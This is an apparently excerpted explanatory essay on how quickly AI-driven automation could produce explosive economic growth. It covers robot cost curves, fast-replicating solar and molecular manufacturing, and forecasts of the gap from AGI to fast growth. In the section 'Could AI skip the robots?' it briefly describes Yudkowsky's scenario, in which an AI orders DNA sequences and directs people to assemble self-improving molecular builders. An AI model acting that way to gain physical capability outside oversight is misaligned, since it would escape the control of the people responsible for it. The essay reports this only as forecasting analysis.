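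The speed-up could stop early if only robots became cheaper. In Binder's model, even free robots and computing would raise the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.85 a year. Doubling the growth rate would also require much cheaper machine tools, buildings and power stations. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that if one of these got cheaper more slowly with experience, it could hold back everything else.

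Older industries are likely to have this problem because they have so much experience. If steel production had grown by 3% a year for a very long time, all the steel ever made would equal about 33 years of current output. Even if output doubled every year from now on, it would take 4.6 years to double that total, and by then yearly output would be 24 times as high. Humanoid makers double their experience much sooner because they have made so few robots. AI could improve steelmaking through research without waiting for experience, but there may not be much left to gain. The best iron and aluminium plants use less than about twice the minimum energy that the chemistry requires, and decades of engineering have barely changed this.

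Delays also reduce the benefit of lower costs. Under the equation g = r × e^(−gτ), with Binder's average delay of 0.29 years, halving costs doubles r from 0.70 to 1.40 but raises growth by only three-quarters, from 0.59 to 1.04. After costs had halved four times, output would double about every ten weeks, compared with every four weeks if growth had doubled each time. To keep accelerating, an economy would have to build factories faster as well as more cheaply.

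### Would smarter AI learn more from each robot?

A reader commenting on Davidson and Hadshar's study objected that these curves describe human engineers. A superintelligent AI could learn more from each robot it built, so it should need fewer doublings to halve the cost.

One of the authors replied that this would probably produce a one-time gain. If AI learned ten times as much from each robot, it would reach a given doubling time with 10 billion robots instead of 100 billion, but from then on costs would fall along the same curve. A permanently steeper curve would require AI's advantage to keep growing, from ten times as much learning per robot to more than a thousand times as much, and the author saw no reason to expect that.

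The reader replied with the example of a rope bridge. Modern engineers can calculate the loads and build one that works the first time, while people without physics might have needed a thousand failures. The author agreed that superintelligent AI might find similar shortcuts, which could give it an enormous advantage. If the shortcuts came gradually, they would look like a steeper curve.

The disagreement makes little difference to the six-year example above. A tenfold advantage in learning equals 3.3 doublings of experience, which cuts initial costs by a little more than half and shortens the six years to about 2.8. A steeper curve, on which costs halve with every one and a half doublings of experience, shortens the six years to three.

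### Older and less durable machines

Some improvements require no inventions. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates what would happen if companies chose their production methods again once robots and computers could do the work for about 8% of a human wage.

The surest saving comes from removing things that exist only for people. A mine without human workers doesn't need offices, a payroll department or cabs on its trucks. Better management adds less. The top tenth of manufacturing plants produce roughly 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs, but Binder attributes only about a third of the variation in productivity between plants to things AI could change, such as management and research.

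Firms could also build machines that wear out sooner. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so the machine would do almost all of its work after it had become a negligible part of industry. A cheaper machine that lasted a few years would be a better investment.

Finally, they could bring back older methods. A steel mill from 1947 might need fifty workers where a modern one needs five, but it needs less equipment per tonne of steel. Binder compared input-output tables from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017, and used a computer to find the cheapest method from those years for each of 97 goods that have changed little enough to compare.

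| Methods used | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2017 | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without offices and other things for people | 0.88 | 9 months |
| Also with better management, less durable capital and more robot labour | 1.28–1.41 | 6 to 6.5 months |
| Without things for people, and with older methods for the most comparable goods | 1.12 | 7 months |
| Older methods for all 97 goods, with better management and less durable capital | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5 to 5 months |

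(All rows include construction delays, shortened by AGI, but not consumption.)

Binder's central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. The evidence is best for the slow end of that range, because the row with a doubling time of seven months compares goods in physical units such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours. The faster rows depend on how far the durability of capital could be reduced, and those figures are estimates by the AI model Claude that aren't based on measurements.

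None of these rows allows for poorer ores or a switch to solar power. Today's solar systems take about 1.57 years to generate as much energy as was used to build them, so an economy that ran on them could grow at a rate of at most 1/1.57, or 0.64, a year. It would take at least 13 months to double, however efficient its steel mills were. To double in four to eight months, an economy would have to keep burning fossil fuels or find a much better way to make electricity.

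### A solar system that lasts one year

Solar panels take so long to generate as much energy as was used to make them partly because manufacturers build them to survive 25 years outdoors. In the fourth part of his series, Binder designs a system that lasts only one year.

The panel is a thin plastic film, similar to the sheets farmers lay over soil, which robots roll out and staple to the ground. It contains two light-absorbing layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that work in very thin films, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A square metre weighs about 100 grams and takes 4.08 million joules to make. At a sunny site it delivers 40 watts on average over day and night, so it repays that energy in

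4,080,000 / 40 = 102,000 seconds,

or about 28 hours.

A useful system also needs cables, voltage converters, a long transmission line and batteries for the night. Binder chooses iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. With a 1,000-kilometre line, the whole system generates as much energy as it took to build in 10.4 days. If making each material took only the minimum energy that chemistry allows, this would fall to about three days.

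The factories that make all this take energy to build too. They could normally spread that cost over decades of production, but in a fast-growing economy most factories are new and haven't produced much yet. The faster the growth, the more factory energy each solar system has to repay. In Binder's model this adds 154g days to the payback time, where g is the growth rate per day, and the fastest possible growth satisfies

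g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1.

The solution is g = 0.054 a day, so the system doubles in 13 days. Allowing time to process materials and build the factories raises the doubling time to 16 days. Without those delays, but with factories and suppliers that need as much capital as today's, it would be 32 days.

The design relies on some unproven parts. Companies don't yet make these perovskite panels on a large scale, and tests have run the battery's catalyst for only hundreds of hours, when it would need to last a year. Known reserves of caesium, which the panels contain, would run out after a few doublings of world energy use, though other designs might not need it. Slow freight would matter less. Even with a delay of 12 days at every step of the supply chain, Binder's four designs, with and without batteries and long power lines, could double in ten days to a month.

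But these results apply only to energy. If energy were free and everything else stayed as it is today, Binder's maximum growth rate, ignoring construction delays, would rise from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, or a doubling every five and a half months. For the whole economy to double in weeks, engineers would have to redesign machine tools, robots and chip factories as drastically as he has redesigned the solar panel. He thinks the long supply chains for this equipment might well limit growth more than energy does, and nobody has yet made a comparable calculation for them.

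One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* proposed making the machines smaller. Many industrial processes run about five times as fast at a fifth of the size, because their parts travel shorter distances. Combining this with several of Binder's other changes, the reader estimated that a miniature machine shop could double in about five weeks and could later build full-sized machines. But ovens and electric motors don't speed up in the same way, so a miniature steelworks might gain much less than a miniature lathe.

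### What fruit flies and rats show

Some animals reproduce much faster than any factory can. A fruit fly grows from egg to adult in about a week in warm conditions, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that fruit fly populations can double in days under ideal conditions, and rats in about six weeks. They chose animals with brains because bacteria, which can double in hours, may be too simple to build a modern economy.

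These examples prove that the laws of physics allow a complicated machine, with sensors, muscles and a controller, to copy itself within days. Even faster copying may be possible, since evolution never optimized for the quickest replicator. Another reader made this point after Davidson and Hadshar suggested days or weeks as an upper bound.

The comparison is a much weaker guide to industry. Flies grow on ripe fruit, which plants have made from air, water and sunlight, while a factory has to start with rock. An automated industry would also have to produce things that no animal makes, such as steel beams, copper cable and computer chips, many of which require furnaces or extremely clean rooms. Algae are a closer comparison because they live on sunlight and can double in a few hours, but they can't generate electricity or carry energy across a continent.

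Rats also need only food and shelter to make more rats, while a robot factory needs parts from thousands of other factories, all of which have to double as well. Animals therefore make it plausible that some future technology could double in weeks, possibly by building things atom by atom, but they don't show that we could reach that speed by improving today's factories.

### How many doublings the Earth allows

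Growth on Earth eventually runs out of energy or space. People now use energy at an average rate of about 18 terawatts (TW). By Binder's estimate, covering all the world's land with his solar film would supply about 6,000 TW. The number of doublings between the two is

log₂(6,000/18) ≈ 8.4.

Covering all the land with solar panels would leave no room for farms, forests or cities. Covering a tenth of it would allow about five doublings. Replacing engines with electric motors, which waste less energy, might add one more, and panels at sea could add others.

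Nuclear fission or fusion would take up far less land, but nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 TW of sunlight. Adding another 1%, or 1,200 TW, would warm the planet by about 0.7°C before counting effects such as melting ice. Energy use would reach that level after six doublings from today. Solar panels add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight anyway.

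These limits also restrict how short the doubling time could become. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoids, each using as much energy as a human body. Reaching that number from 100,000 humanoids would take about 30 doublings. By then, according to their experience curves, the doubling time would fall from a year to a few days in the cautious case and to less than a second in the most aggressive one.

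But robots can't multiply for long without more mines and factories, and industry as a whole starts from 18 TW, which leaves room for only eight or nine doublings before solar panels cover all the land. If costs halve every three doublings, the doubling time would fall only to about three months by then. The economy would reach that point in about five years, compared with a little over eight if it kept doubling once a year.

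## Molecular manufacturing and how long it might take

A bacterium contains the machinery to build another bacterium, molecule by molecule. Molecular manufacturing would do something similar with materials that living things can't make, such as metals and semiconductors. Nobody has built a machine that can do this. Some forecasters expect AI to invent one within a year or two of surpassing human scientists, while others think it could take decades or prove impossible.

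### What Drexler proposed

The engineer Eric Drexler worked out the idea in detail in *Nanosystems* (1992). Chemists usually make a compound by mixing ingredients and letting the molecules collide at random. In Drexler's design, a tiny arm presses a reactive molecule against a chosen spot on the object it is building, and the molecule bonds there. The arm is precise to about 0.1 nanometres, which is less than the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. Conveyors bring more molecules, and larger arms join the finished pieces into bigger ones. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that this doesn't require a "universal assembler" that could make any possible object.

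Machines this small could work extremely fast. Drexler argues in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* that the natural speed of a moving part doesn't depend on its size. If an arm one metre long moves its tip at one metre a second, it makes about one stroke a second. An arm a millionth as long would move its tip at the same speed and make about a million strokes a second. If each arm handles parts in proportion to its own size, a kilogram of the small arms would process a million times as much material per second as a kilogram of the large ones.

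Such machines could also copy themselves quickly. The simplest assembler in *Nanosystems* has about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004). If it placed one atom at a time, a million times a second, it would take 20 seconds to place as many atoms as it contains. A machine a thousand times slower would need about five and a half hours.

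A single assembler could never build anything large, though, which is why Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, combines many small fabricators in one factory. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, and one machine placing a million a second would need 1.6 trillion years. To finish in an hour would take

5 × 10²⁵ / (10⁶ × 3,600) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁶

machines. If each had 20 million atoms, they would weigh only about 6 grams altogether, not counting conveyors, power supply and cooling. Getting from one machine to that many takes 54 doublings, or less than two weeks at five and a half hours each.

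A whole factory wouldn't have the millionfold advantage, because its speed depends on the last and largest assembly steps. Drexler therefore expects a kilogram of factory to produce about as much as a kilogram of ordinary final-assembly equipment. But the factory would start from simple chemicals, so it wouldn't need smelters, rolling mills or parts makers. An industry of such factories would also need energy, and even an ideal version of Binder's one-year solar system would take about three days to generate the energy used to make it. The economy would therefore take longer than minutes to double, even if machines could copy themselves in minutes.

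Heat is an obvious problem, because it keeps atoms shaking. Drexler's answer is to make the arms stiff. With a stiffness of 20 newtons per metre, heat typically moves the tip by 0.014 nanometres, while an error would require about 0.15. Pushing it that far takes

½ × 20 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰)² ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules,

about 54 times the thermal energy scale at room temperature, and jolts that large are extremely rare. Drexler thinks heat could cause as few as one error in 10¹⁵ operations. Even then, a kilogram of carbon built atom by atom would contain about 50 billion errors, so large products would have to work despite some faulty parts.

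### How it differs from other nanotechnology

Drexler introduced the word "nanotechnology" for molecular manufacturing in the 1980s, but it now mostly refers to other work. The US government's definition, which appears in the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), covers research and development on structures of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. This includes fine particles and computer chips, whether or not each molecule is put in a chosen place.

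Living cells already do something close to molecular manufacturing. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, joins building blocks one at a time in an order set by genetic instructions, which engineers can already change. But cells work in water and build with soft materials, so an engineered bacterium might multiply very fast and still be unable to make an electric motor. Some proposals for semi-biological machines would combine the chemistry of cells with parts that evolution never produced. These machines might be easier to invent than Drexler's factories, because cells can already assemble molecules and copy themselves.

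### The dispute with Smalley

In *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, Baum (2003) introduced an exchange of letters between Drexler and Richard Smalley, a chemist who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering carbon molecules called fullerenes. Two years earlier, Smalley had argued that an assembler would need many fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction. He said that the fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to fit, and that the atoms they handled would stick to them.

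Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He said his machines would move whole molecules, whose atoms are already bonded together, and that enzymes and ribosomes don't need fingers either. Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from. He said enzymes work only in water and can't make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon, and that nobody knew how to do that kind of chemistry without water.

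Drexler answered that his factories contain no enzymes. Holding two molecules in the right position would let them collide repeatedly at the best angle and keep them away from anything else they might react with. Smalley accepted that pushing molecules together causes a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. To get the right one, a machine would need something like an enzyme to surround the molecules and guide them. He expected only "a very, very short list" of reactions to work reliably without this.

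Drexler was right about the fingers, but Smalley's last objection is much harder to answer. Whether it holds depends on how many useful reactions a machine can control by position alone, which only experiments can show. Smalley overstated the need for water. *Molecular Self-Assembly*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 2006 review, mentions enzymes that work at unusual temperatures and pressures, and notes that the proteins that make oxygen in photosynthesis don't operate in a watery environment. These examples make semi-biological machines more plausible, but don't show that a mechanical arm working without water can build with diamond.

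The Council's committee also examined Drexler's proposal and found that his arguments used accepted science, but that building the structures would require "tools that do not yet exist". It saw no fundamental physical barrier to patterning surfaces at the scale of atoms, and calculated that chipmakers would reach that scale in about 40 years if they kept halving their smallest features every five years. But it left the proposal unproven, concluding that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rates or efficiency of a molecular factory. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

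### What researchers have built

In 1990, researchers at IBM moved single xenon atoms to spell out the company's initials, though the atoms stay in place only at very low temperatures. By 2004, an Australian project had put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a silicon crystal. The researchers covered the surface with hydrogen, then used a very sharp metal tip to remove selected hydrogen atoms, leaving gaps for the phosphorus. This method is close to the precision Drexler proposed but much slower, and it makes patterns in a surface rather than machine parts.

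The most direct attempt at his proposal, the Nanofactory Collaboration, made little progress. It was founded in the early 2000s and hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030, as the blogger titotal (2023) recounts in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*. A plan on the Lifeboat Foundation's website estimated that its first phase, building very simple diamond structures, would cost about $5 million over five years, and warned that the whole project could easily take twice as long and cost ten times as much.

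Almost everyone in the group worked on theory. One of its papers simulated a tool that places a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Since nothing can simply grip an atom, the tool has to bond to the pair, bond the pair to the surface and then pull free. The tool tore the carbon back off the surface in four out of five simulations with a germanium tip, and in all of them with a silicon tip. Two tools could also fuse if they touched. A later paper used a more detailed simulation and found that the germanium tip worked every time, a result that titotal, a computational physicist, finds hard to believe.

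The collaboration's only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months. Diamond's surface is so hard to image that apparently only one group had managed it, and without an image nobody could tell whether an atom was in the right place. Moriarty's team switched to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch. By 2023 titotal considered this line of research fairly dead, although a reader knew of at least two private companies still pursuing it.

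Softer materials have worked much better. Researchers have folded DNA into cubes, spheres and flasks, and one team used a DNA robot to attack tumours in mice. British chemists made a molecular arm that picks up another molecule, carries it to a new position and releases it. They control the arm by changing the acidity of the surrounding liquid.

Protein design has advanced further still. In 2006 the National Research Council cited natural proteins that researchers had altered, including a molecular motor that zinc could switch off. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for designing entirely new proteins by computer, and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for using AI to predict the shapes of natural ones. These advances help most with the semi-biological route. A designer can now order a protein with roughly the right shape, but nobody has made a set of such parts that can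 build a general-purpose factory.

### Is a year or two enough?

Cotra has written that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Epoch AI's JS Denain and Anson Ho divide this into two claims. They find it plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it automated AI research. They are less sure that a shortage of brilliant workers is the main obstacle to such inventions, because almost nobody has worked out how hard they would be to develop.

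Others have made similar guesses. *The future will be weirder than that* suggests that people could develop molecular nanotechnology with another 500 years of progress, and that AI working 100 times as fast could do it in about five. This assumes that everything speeds up equally. If a tenth of those 500 years went on experiments that nobody could hurry, the total would be

450/100 + 50 = 54.5 years.

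Running many experiments at once would shorten the 50 years, but only where one experiment doesn't depend on the result of another.

Denain and Ho propose to replace such guesses with a method. Researchers first choose a technology and define it exactly. Next, they state their assumptions about AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think, how much computing power each needs and what equipment they can use. Then they estimate how much time or what resources those workers would need. The assumed AI doesn't have to be a realistic superintelligence. If a billion AIs as good as top human experts could build a nanofactory in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If the expert-level AIs probably couldn't, people who still expect the technology soon would have to say which extra ability makes the difference. The only public example Denain and Ho could think of is Binder's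 work on solar power, not nanotechnology.

To apply the method to molecular manufacturing, we could start with the goal of a tabletop factory that copies itself within a day from simple chemicals and can also build motors and computers. Suppose a billion expert-level AIs work on it and can use all of today's laboratories, with people or robots handling the samples.

| Stage | Computation | Experiments that must follow one another | Tools not yet built |
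|---|---|---|---|
| Place one molecule reliably | Compare thousands of tips, surfaces and reactions | Try the best ones and find out why they fail | Dependable imaging of surfaces such as diamond |
| Build a solid part | Plan the order of the steps | Build, inspect and correct, layer by layer | Tips that survive and reload after millions of uses |
| Run many arms at once | Design the array and its controls | Find faults that appear only when arms work together | Large arrays of identical arms |
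| Make a complete copy | Design the whole factory | Run it, repair it and redesign it | Most of the factory |

AI could finish most of the work in the computation column very quickly, so the total time would depend mainly on the experiments. If the project needs 200 rounds of building and testing, each depending on the one before, it would take almost four years at one round a week and less than seven months at one round a day. Cotra's estimate looks reasonable at the daily pace. But if the project needs 5,000 rounds, even daily rounds would take nearly 14 years. Nobody knows how many rounds it would need, and inventing the missing tools would take additional time. The early stages would probably be the slowest, because the first crude molecular machines could help build better ones.

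### Can simulation replace experiments?

The number of rounds of experiments depends a great deal on how well AI can predict the results. In titotal's view, no advance in theory will make experiments unnecessary. The equations that govern electrons are too hard to solve exactly for anything but very small systems, and good approximations can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. Experiments also take time because somebody has to order parts, prepare samples and maintain the equipment. At the current rate of research, titotal guesses that molecular nanotechnology is at least 60 years away, if it ever comes.

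Some readers replied that weeks of computing would be only a small obstacle for a patient AI. One argued that even AI as good as a talented PhD student would make theoretical work almost unlimited and could find much better approximations. Another complained that the essay mostly considers human research in the near future. This matters because titotal's main analysis covers roughly the next decade and assumes no intelligence explosion, whereas Cotra's claim starts after one. His brief remarks about superhuman AI depend on laboratory delays, many of which robots could reduce.

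Drexler offers a better reason for optimism about simulation. Engineers can choose stiff structures and well-understood reactions, for which small calculation errors matter little, and leave wide safety margins, so they don't have to predict how every molecule behaves. Aircraft designers similarly avoid shapes whose airflow they can't predict. However, Drexler acknowledges that these stiff structures are among the hardest to make. The first machines would probably be made of floppy proteins or DNA, which are easier to make but harder to simulate, so AI would need the most experiments at the start.

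In the diamond project, simulations revealed that tools might fuse together, so nobody had to discover this in the laboratory. But the experiments ended because nobody could see the surface properly, and the simulations did not help with that. An AI that knew the experimental literature would probably have noticed this problem and chosen silicon from the start. Better simulation and planning could therefore remove a large share, perhaps most, of the failed rounds, though probably not the need to invent new instruments.

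### Could AI skip the robots?

In the debate with Lee, Cotra suggested that AI might skip the robot stage. Superintelligent systems in a data centre could direct people and a few robots to do laboratory research, which might produce small, semi-biological machines that copy themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, describes a more detailed version. An AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, has someone mix the proteins to form a crude molecular builder, and uses that to make better builders until it can work with diamond.

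Molecular manufacturing would avoid the years it takes to get robots from a good prototype to mass production. Nearly all the delay would come before the first molecular machine works, because that machine could then multiply into quadrillions within weeks. If AI could build the first one, it would need a few laboratories to do so rather than millions of robots.

But a tiny machine that can copy itself isn't enough to create an industry. It has to find every ingredient it needs, and *Grey goo is unlikely* points out that a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria. It also has to stop copying itself at some point and build something useful. Davidson and Hadshar suggest such machines might switch to making larger, more complex machines under certain conditions, or take instructions from AI. The step from proteins to harder materials is also uncertain, and titotal asks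 how a soft biological machine would stop two diamond tools from sticking together. Lee thinks sufficiently smart AI would probably find some way around such problems, but that it might take decades.

Davidson and Hadshar put nanotechnology last for a different reason. They expect that robot factories will eventually be unable to build large objects any faster, which would make smaller machines worth developing. Small machines have more surface for their volume, so they can take in materials faster. A cube a micrometre across has a million times as much surface per unit of volume as a cube a metre across. This explains why industry would eventually move to small machines, but it doesn't rule out AI inventing them early, and Davidson and Hadshar allow that it might.

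A stronger argument for their order is that robots need much less new science. One of titotal's readers made a similar point by asking whether anyone who could build microscopic self-copying machines wouldn't find it easier to build large ones first. Bacteria show that microscopic ones can work, but people already know how to make nearly every part of a large one. An early boom in robots would also provide more laboratories, microscopes and technicians for nanotechnology research. Even Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she expects AI to use human workers to build robots for itself, and in her account of self-sufficient AI the bacteria-like machines appear only at the end. Nanotechnology would be more likely to come first if a handful of laboratories were enough to invent it, or if governments restricted robot factories but not biological research.

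## How many years forecasters put between AGI and explosive growth

Few published forecasts give the number of years between AGI and explosive growth. Most predict when a certain kind of AI will arrive, how fast the economy will grow by some year, or how likely explosive growth is. To compare them, we need to know which event starts each forecaster's count and which event would end it.

### Estimates of the gap itself

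The most direct estimate comes from *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed*, a question on the public forecasting website Metaculus. It counts the years from AGI until real world GDP is first 25% higher than in every previous year. This threshold is slightly below 30%, and the comparison with every previous year excludes recoveries from a slump. In early 2025, the median answer from 63 forecasters was 3.96 years, and the middle half of the probability ran from −1.94 to 14.8 years.

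A negative answer means that explosive growth comes before AGI. At −2, the world economy would grow by 25% in a year, and AGI would follow two years later. The forecasters gave about a one-in-four chance that growth would come first by two years or more. This could happen if AI automated most production before it could do everything the definition of AGI requires. For example, factories might multiply before AI can write a good novel.

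The extreme answers are harder to believe. The forecasters put 4.9% on explosive growth arriving more than 50 years before AGI, which would mean no AGI until at least 2075. They put only 5.7% on it arriving more than 50 years after AGI, so they gave little probability to such growth never coming. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth this century at about a half. The Metaculus forecasters were either much more confident or assumed that the growth would come eventually. The four-year median is therefore best read as an estimate of the gap if explosive growth happens.

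A second question on the site, Metaculus' *Five years after AGI* (2024), is about the world's average annual growth five years after AGI. In November 2025, the estimate from 33 forecasters was 7.64%, at which output doubles in about nine years. This seems to contradict the first forecast, but it may not if the average covers all five years. If the economy grew by 3% a year for four years and by 25% in the fifth, its average growth would be

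(1.03⁴ × 1.25)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 7.1%.

If the question instead refers to growth in the fifth year alone, the second group expected a much slower start than the first. Both groups are small, so neither number is strong evidence.

### Cotra's milestones and Lee's doubts

Cotra measures automation by what would happen if people stopped working. If nobody did any farm work, today's tractors and harvesters would stand idle and the harvest would fall by 100%. In a 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, she defines three milestones that an industry could reach as its machines improve:

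- **Adequacy:** machines can keep producing something without people, however badly.
- **Parity:** the industry would lose more by giving up its AI than by giving up its people.
- **Supremacy:** output would rise if the people left. Chess has reached this point, because a human teammate now only slows the computer down.

She applies these milestones to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything needed to make and run AI, including chip factories, the companies that equip them and power plants. She thinks AI research is very close to adequacy and will reach it within a couple of years. Parity might take another couple of years and supremacy one more, which would put supremacy at around 2031. She expects that by then AI will learn new skills, including how to operate robots and run mines, from far less data. As companies built enough machines for AI to control, AI production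 would go through the same three stages.

Adequacy in AI production is roughly what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI. In January 2026, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that it might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She was counting from the date of the post, so these figures don't directly show how long after AGI it would arrive. She came closer to estimating that gap in an interview with 80,000 Hours. She expects AI that beats every human expert at remote work in the early 2030s, and thinks it might need only another year or two to control enough machines to make more of itself.

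In his debate with Cotra, Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens. He thinks AI might be able to control robots well enough within ten years, which would leave about forty years for the rest of the work on his median timeline.

But explosive physical growth could begin before AI is self-sufficient. Lee thinks AI could in theory run a whole society, with people wearing cameras and following instructions through earpieces, at least a decade before robots could replace those people. He guesses this would take tens of millions of people. Billions of people do physical work today, so an industry that needed only tens of millions could double several times before it ran short of workers. His 50 years is therefore a poor estimate of when fast growth would begin.

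Self-sufficient AI could also arrive without fast growth. At adequacy, machines would only need to sustain themselves and slowly increase in number, and removing the people might still cut output enormously. Cotra's ten-year figure and Lee's fifty-year figure therefore bear more on when people would stop being necessary than on when industry would start doubling every few years.

### Forecasts with dates

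Some forecasters now expect the starting point much sooner than Cotra did. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November post from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. At that point, an AI company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI. This milestone is close to Cotra's parity in AI research, which she expected around 2030. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

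These forecasts are about AI and don't include a growth rate. The AI Futures Project does give growth rates in *AI 2040*, a scenario it published in 2026, but it describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's creators, GDP is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, fast enough to double in less than 14 months. Countries then limit growth to one doubling a year by restricting computing power, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs.

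The scenario's creators put the chance of something like this plan happening at 5–20%. The scenario's growth figures are weak evidence about the gap, because it describes what governments should do. But they show how fast its creators think the economy could grow even after governments agreed to slow AI down.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* (2025) gives a slower forecast. Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman extend current trends in computing power and revenue and arrive at economic growth of about 10% a year by 2035. They joke that economists will find this insanely high and AI researchers insanely low. One of them says that by 2040 things go "bananas" and the method breaks down.

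### How likely is explosive growth at all?

In the spring of 2023, Clancy and Besiroglu estimated the chance of explosive growth once AI can do most or all of the tasks that people do. Besiroglu said 65%. Clancy said 10–20%, and expected growth near the low end of the explosive range if it happened. Besiroglu also thought there was about an 80% chance of such AI this century, which gives an overall chance of

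0.80 × 0.65 = 52%.

They set a demanding threshold of at least ten times the past century's growth rate, sustained for at least a decade. Clancy's example is growth of 20% a year, which would make the economy about six times as large after ten years. An economy that quadrupled within five years and then ran short of human workers wouldn't qualify, although it would easily pass the one-year test on Metaculus. Clancy and more optimistic forecasters may disagree partly because they have booms of different lengths in mind.

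A much larger survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), asked people to forecast growth under fixed assumptions about AI. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it collected answers from 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 forecasters with excellent track records ("superforecasters") and 401 members of the public. Only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, but adjusting for this made little difference to the results.

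All participants considered three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. This scenario goes beyond AGI because it also includes capable robots. It leaves open how many robots there are and how widely firms use AI. On average, the economists gave this scenario a 14% chance.

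| Group | Forecast US growth in 2045–49, rapid scenario | Range from 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |
| AI experts | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |

(Medians of each group's answers.)

Even the AI experts' median forecast is for growth far below explosive rates more than 15 years after capable robots arrive. The economists' figure is only one percentage point higher than the forecast they made without any assumption about AI. In written explanations, economists most often said that AI would spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. Others mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars, or noted that no developed country had sustained double-digit growth.

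Under the same rapid scenario, the economists expect 55% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from about 62% now. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, hardly anyone has a job by the late 2030s. The economists expect people to still do much of the work, even though machines could do it, so their forecast of 3.5% annual growth is not for a fully automated economy.

### Where the disagreement comes from

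Karger and colleagues found in the survey that different beliefs about the economic effects of highly capable AI explained most of the disagreement about long-run growth, while beliefs about the speed of AI progress explained less. This counts against Cunningham's 2025 argument that people mostly disagree about whether such powerful AI will arrive, and much less about what it would do to the economy. If he were right, the forecasts should move closer together when everyone assumes rapid progress.

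This is good evidence about the people who answered, few of whom expect growth near 30%. But "economic effects" is a broad category that includes how many robots companies build, how quickly firms use them, what governments allow and how GDP counts the results. The survey also gave everyone the same description of AI, which removed most of the disagreement that comes from definitions.

Definitions cause a lot of confusion. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel where the moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can. About seven of the ten panellists expected it by 2030, yet eight thought AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she asked about this, some said we more or less have AGI already. Two forecasters who agree about what will happen and when will still report gaps that differ by about five years if one starts counting in 2026, when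 AI can do some office jobs, and the other in 2031, when AI beats every expert.

The choice of measure can make an even bigger difference. In Binder's model, machinery output doubles within months of full automation, while energy output takes four to five years. GDP growth might stay below 25% throughout if machines become cheap and their share of total spending falls sharply. Metaculus and the survey forecast GDP, while Cotra and Lee forecast when AI will no longer need people. Some of the respondents with the highest growth forecasts doubted that US GDP would still be a useful measure, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They questioned, for example, whether US GDP would include production in space.

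Forecasters who agreed on how to define AGI and measure growth would still disagree about how long the steps from AGI to explosive growth take.

| Step | Short estimate | Long estimate |
|---|---|---|
| From AI that can do the thinking to enough capable robots | 1–2 years (Cotra) | 10–20 years after a working prototype (Lee) |
| From full automation to twice today's energy output | 2.4 years (Binder, no delays) | 6.7 years (Binder, long delays and less investment) |
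| From working technology to widespread use | A couple of years at most, within the AI industry (Cotra) | Several decades (economists in the survey) |

These steps overlap, so adding up a column would overstate the total. Firms could build power stations while engineers were still improving robots, and Lee's 10–20 years already includes mass production.

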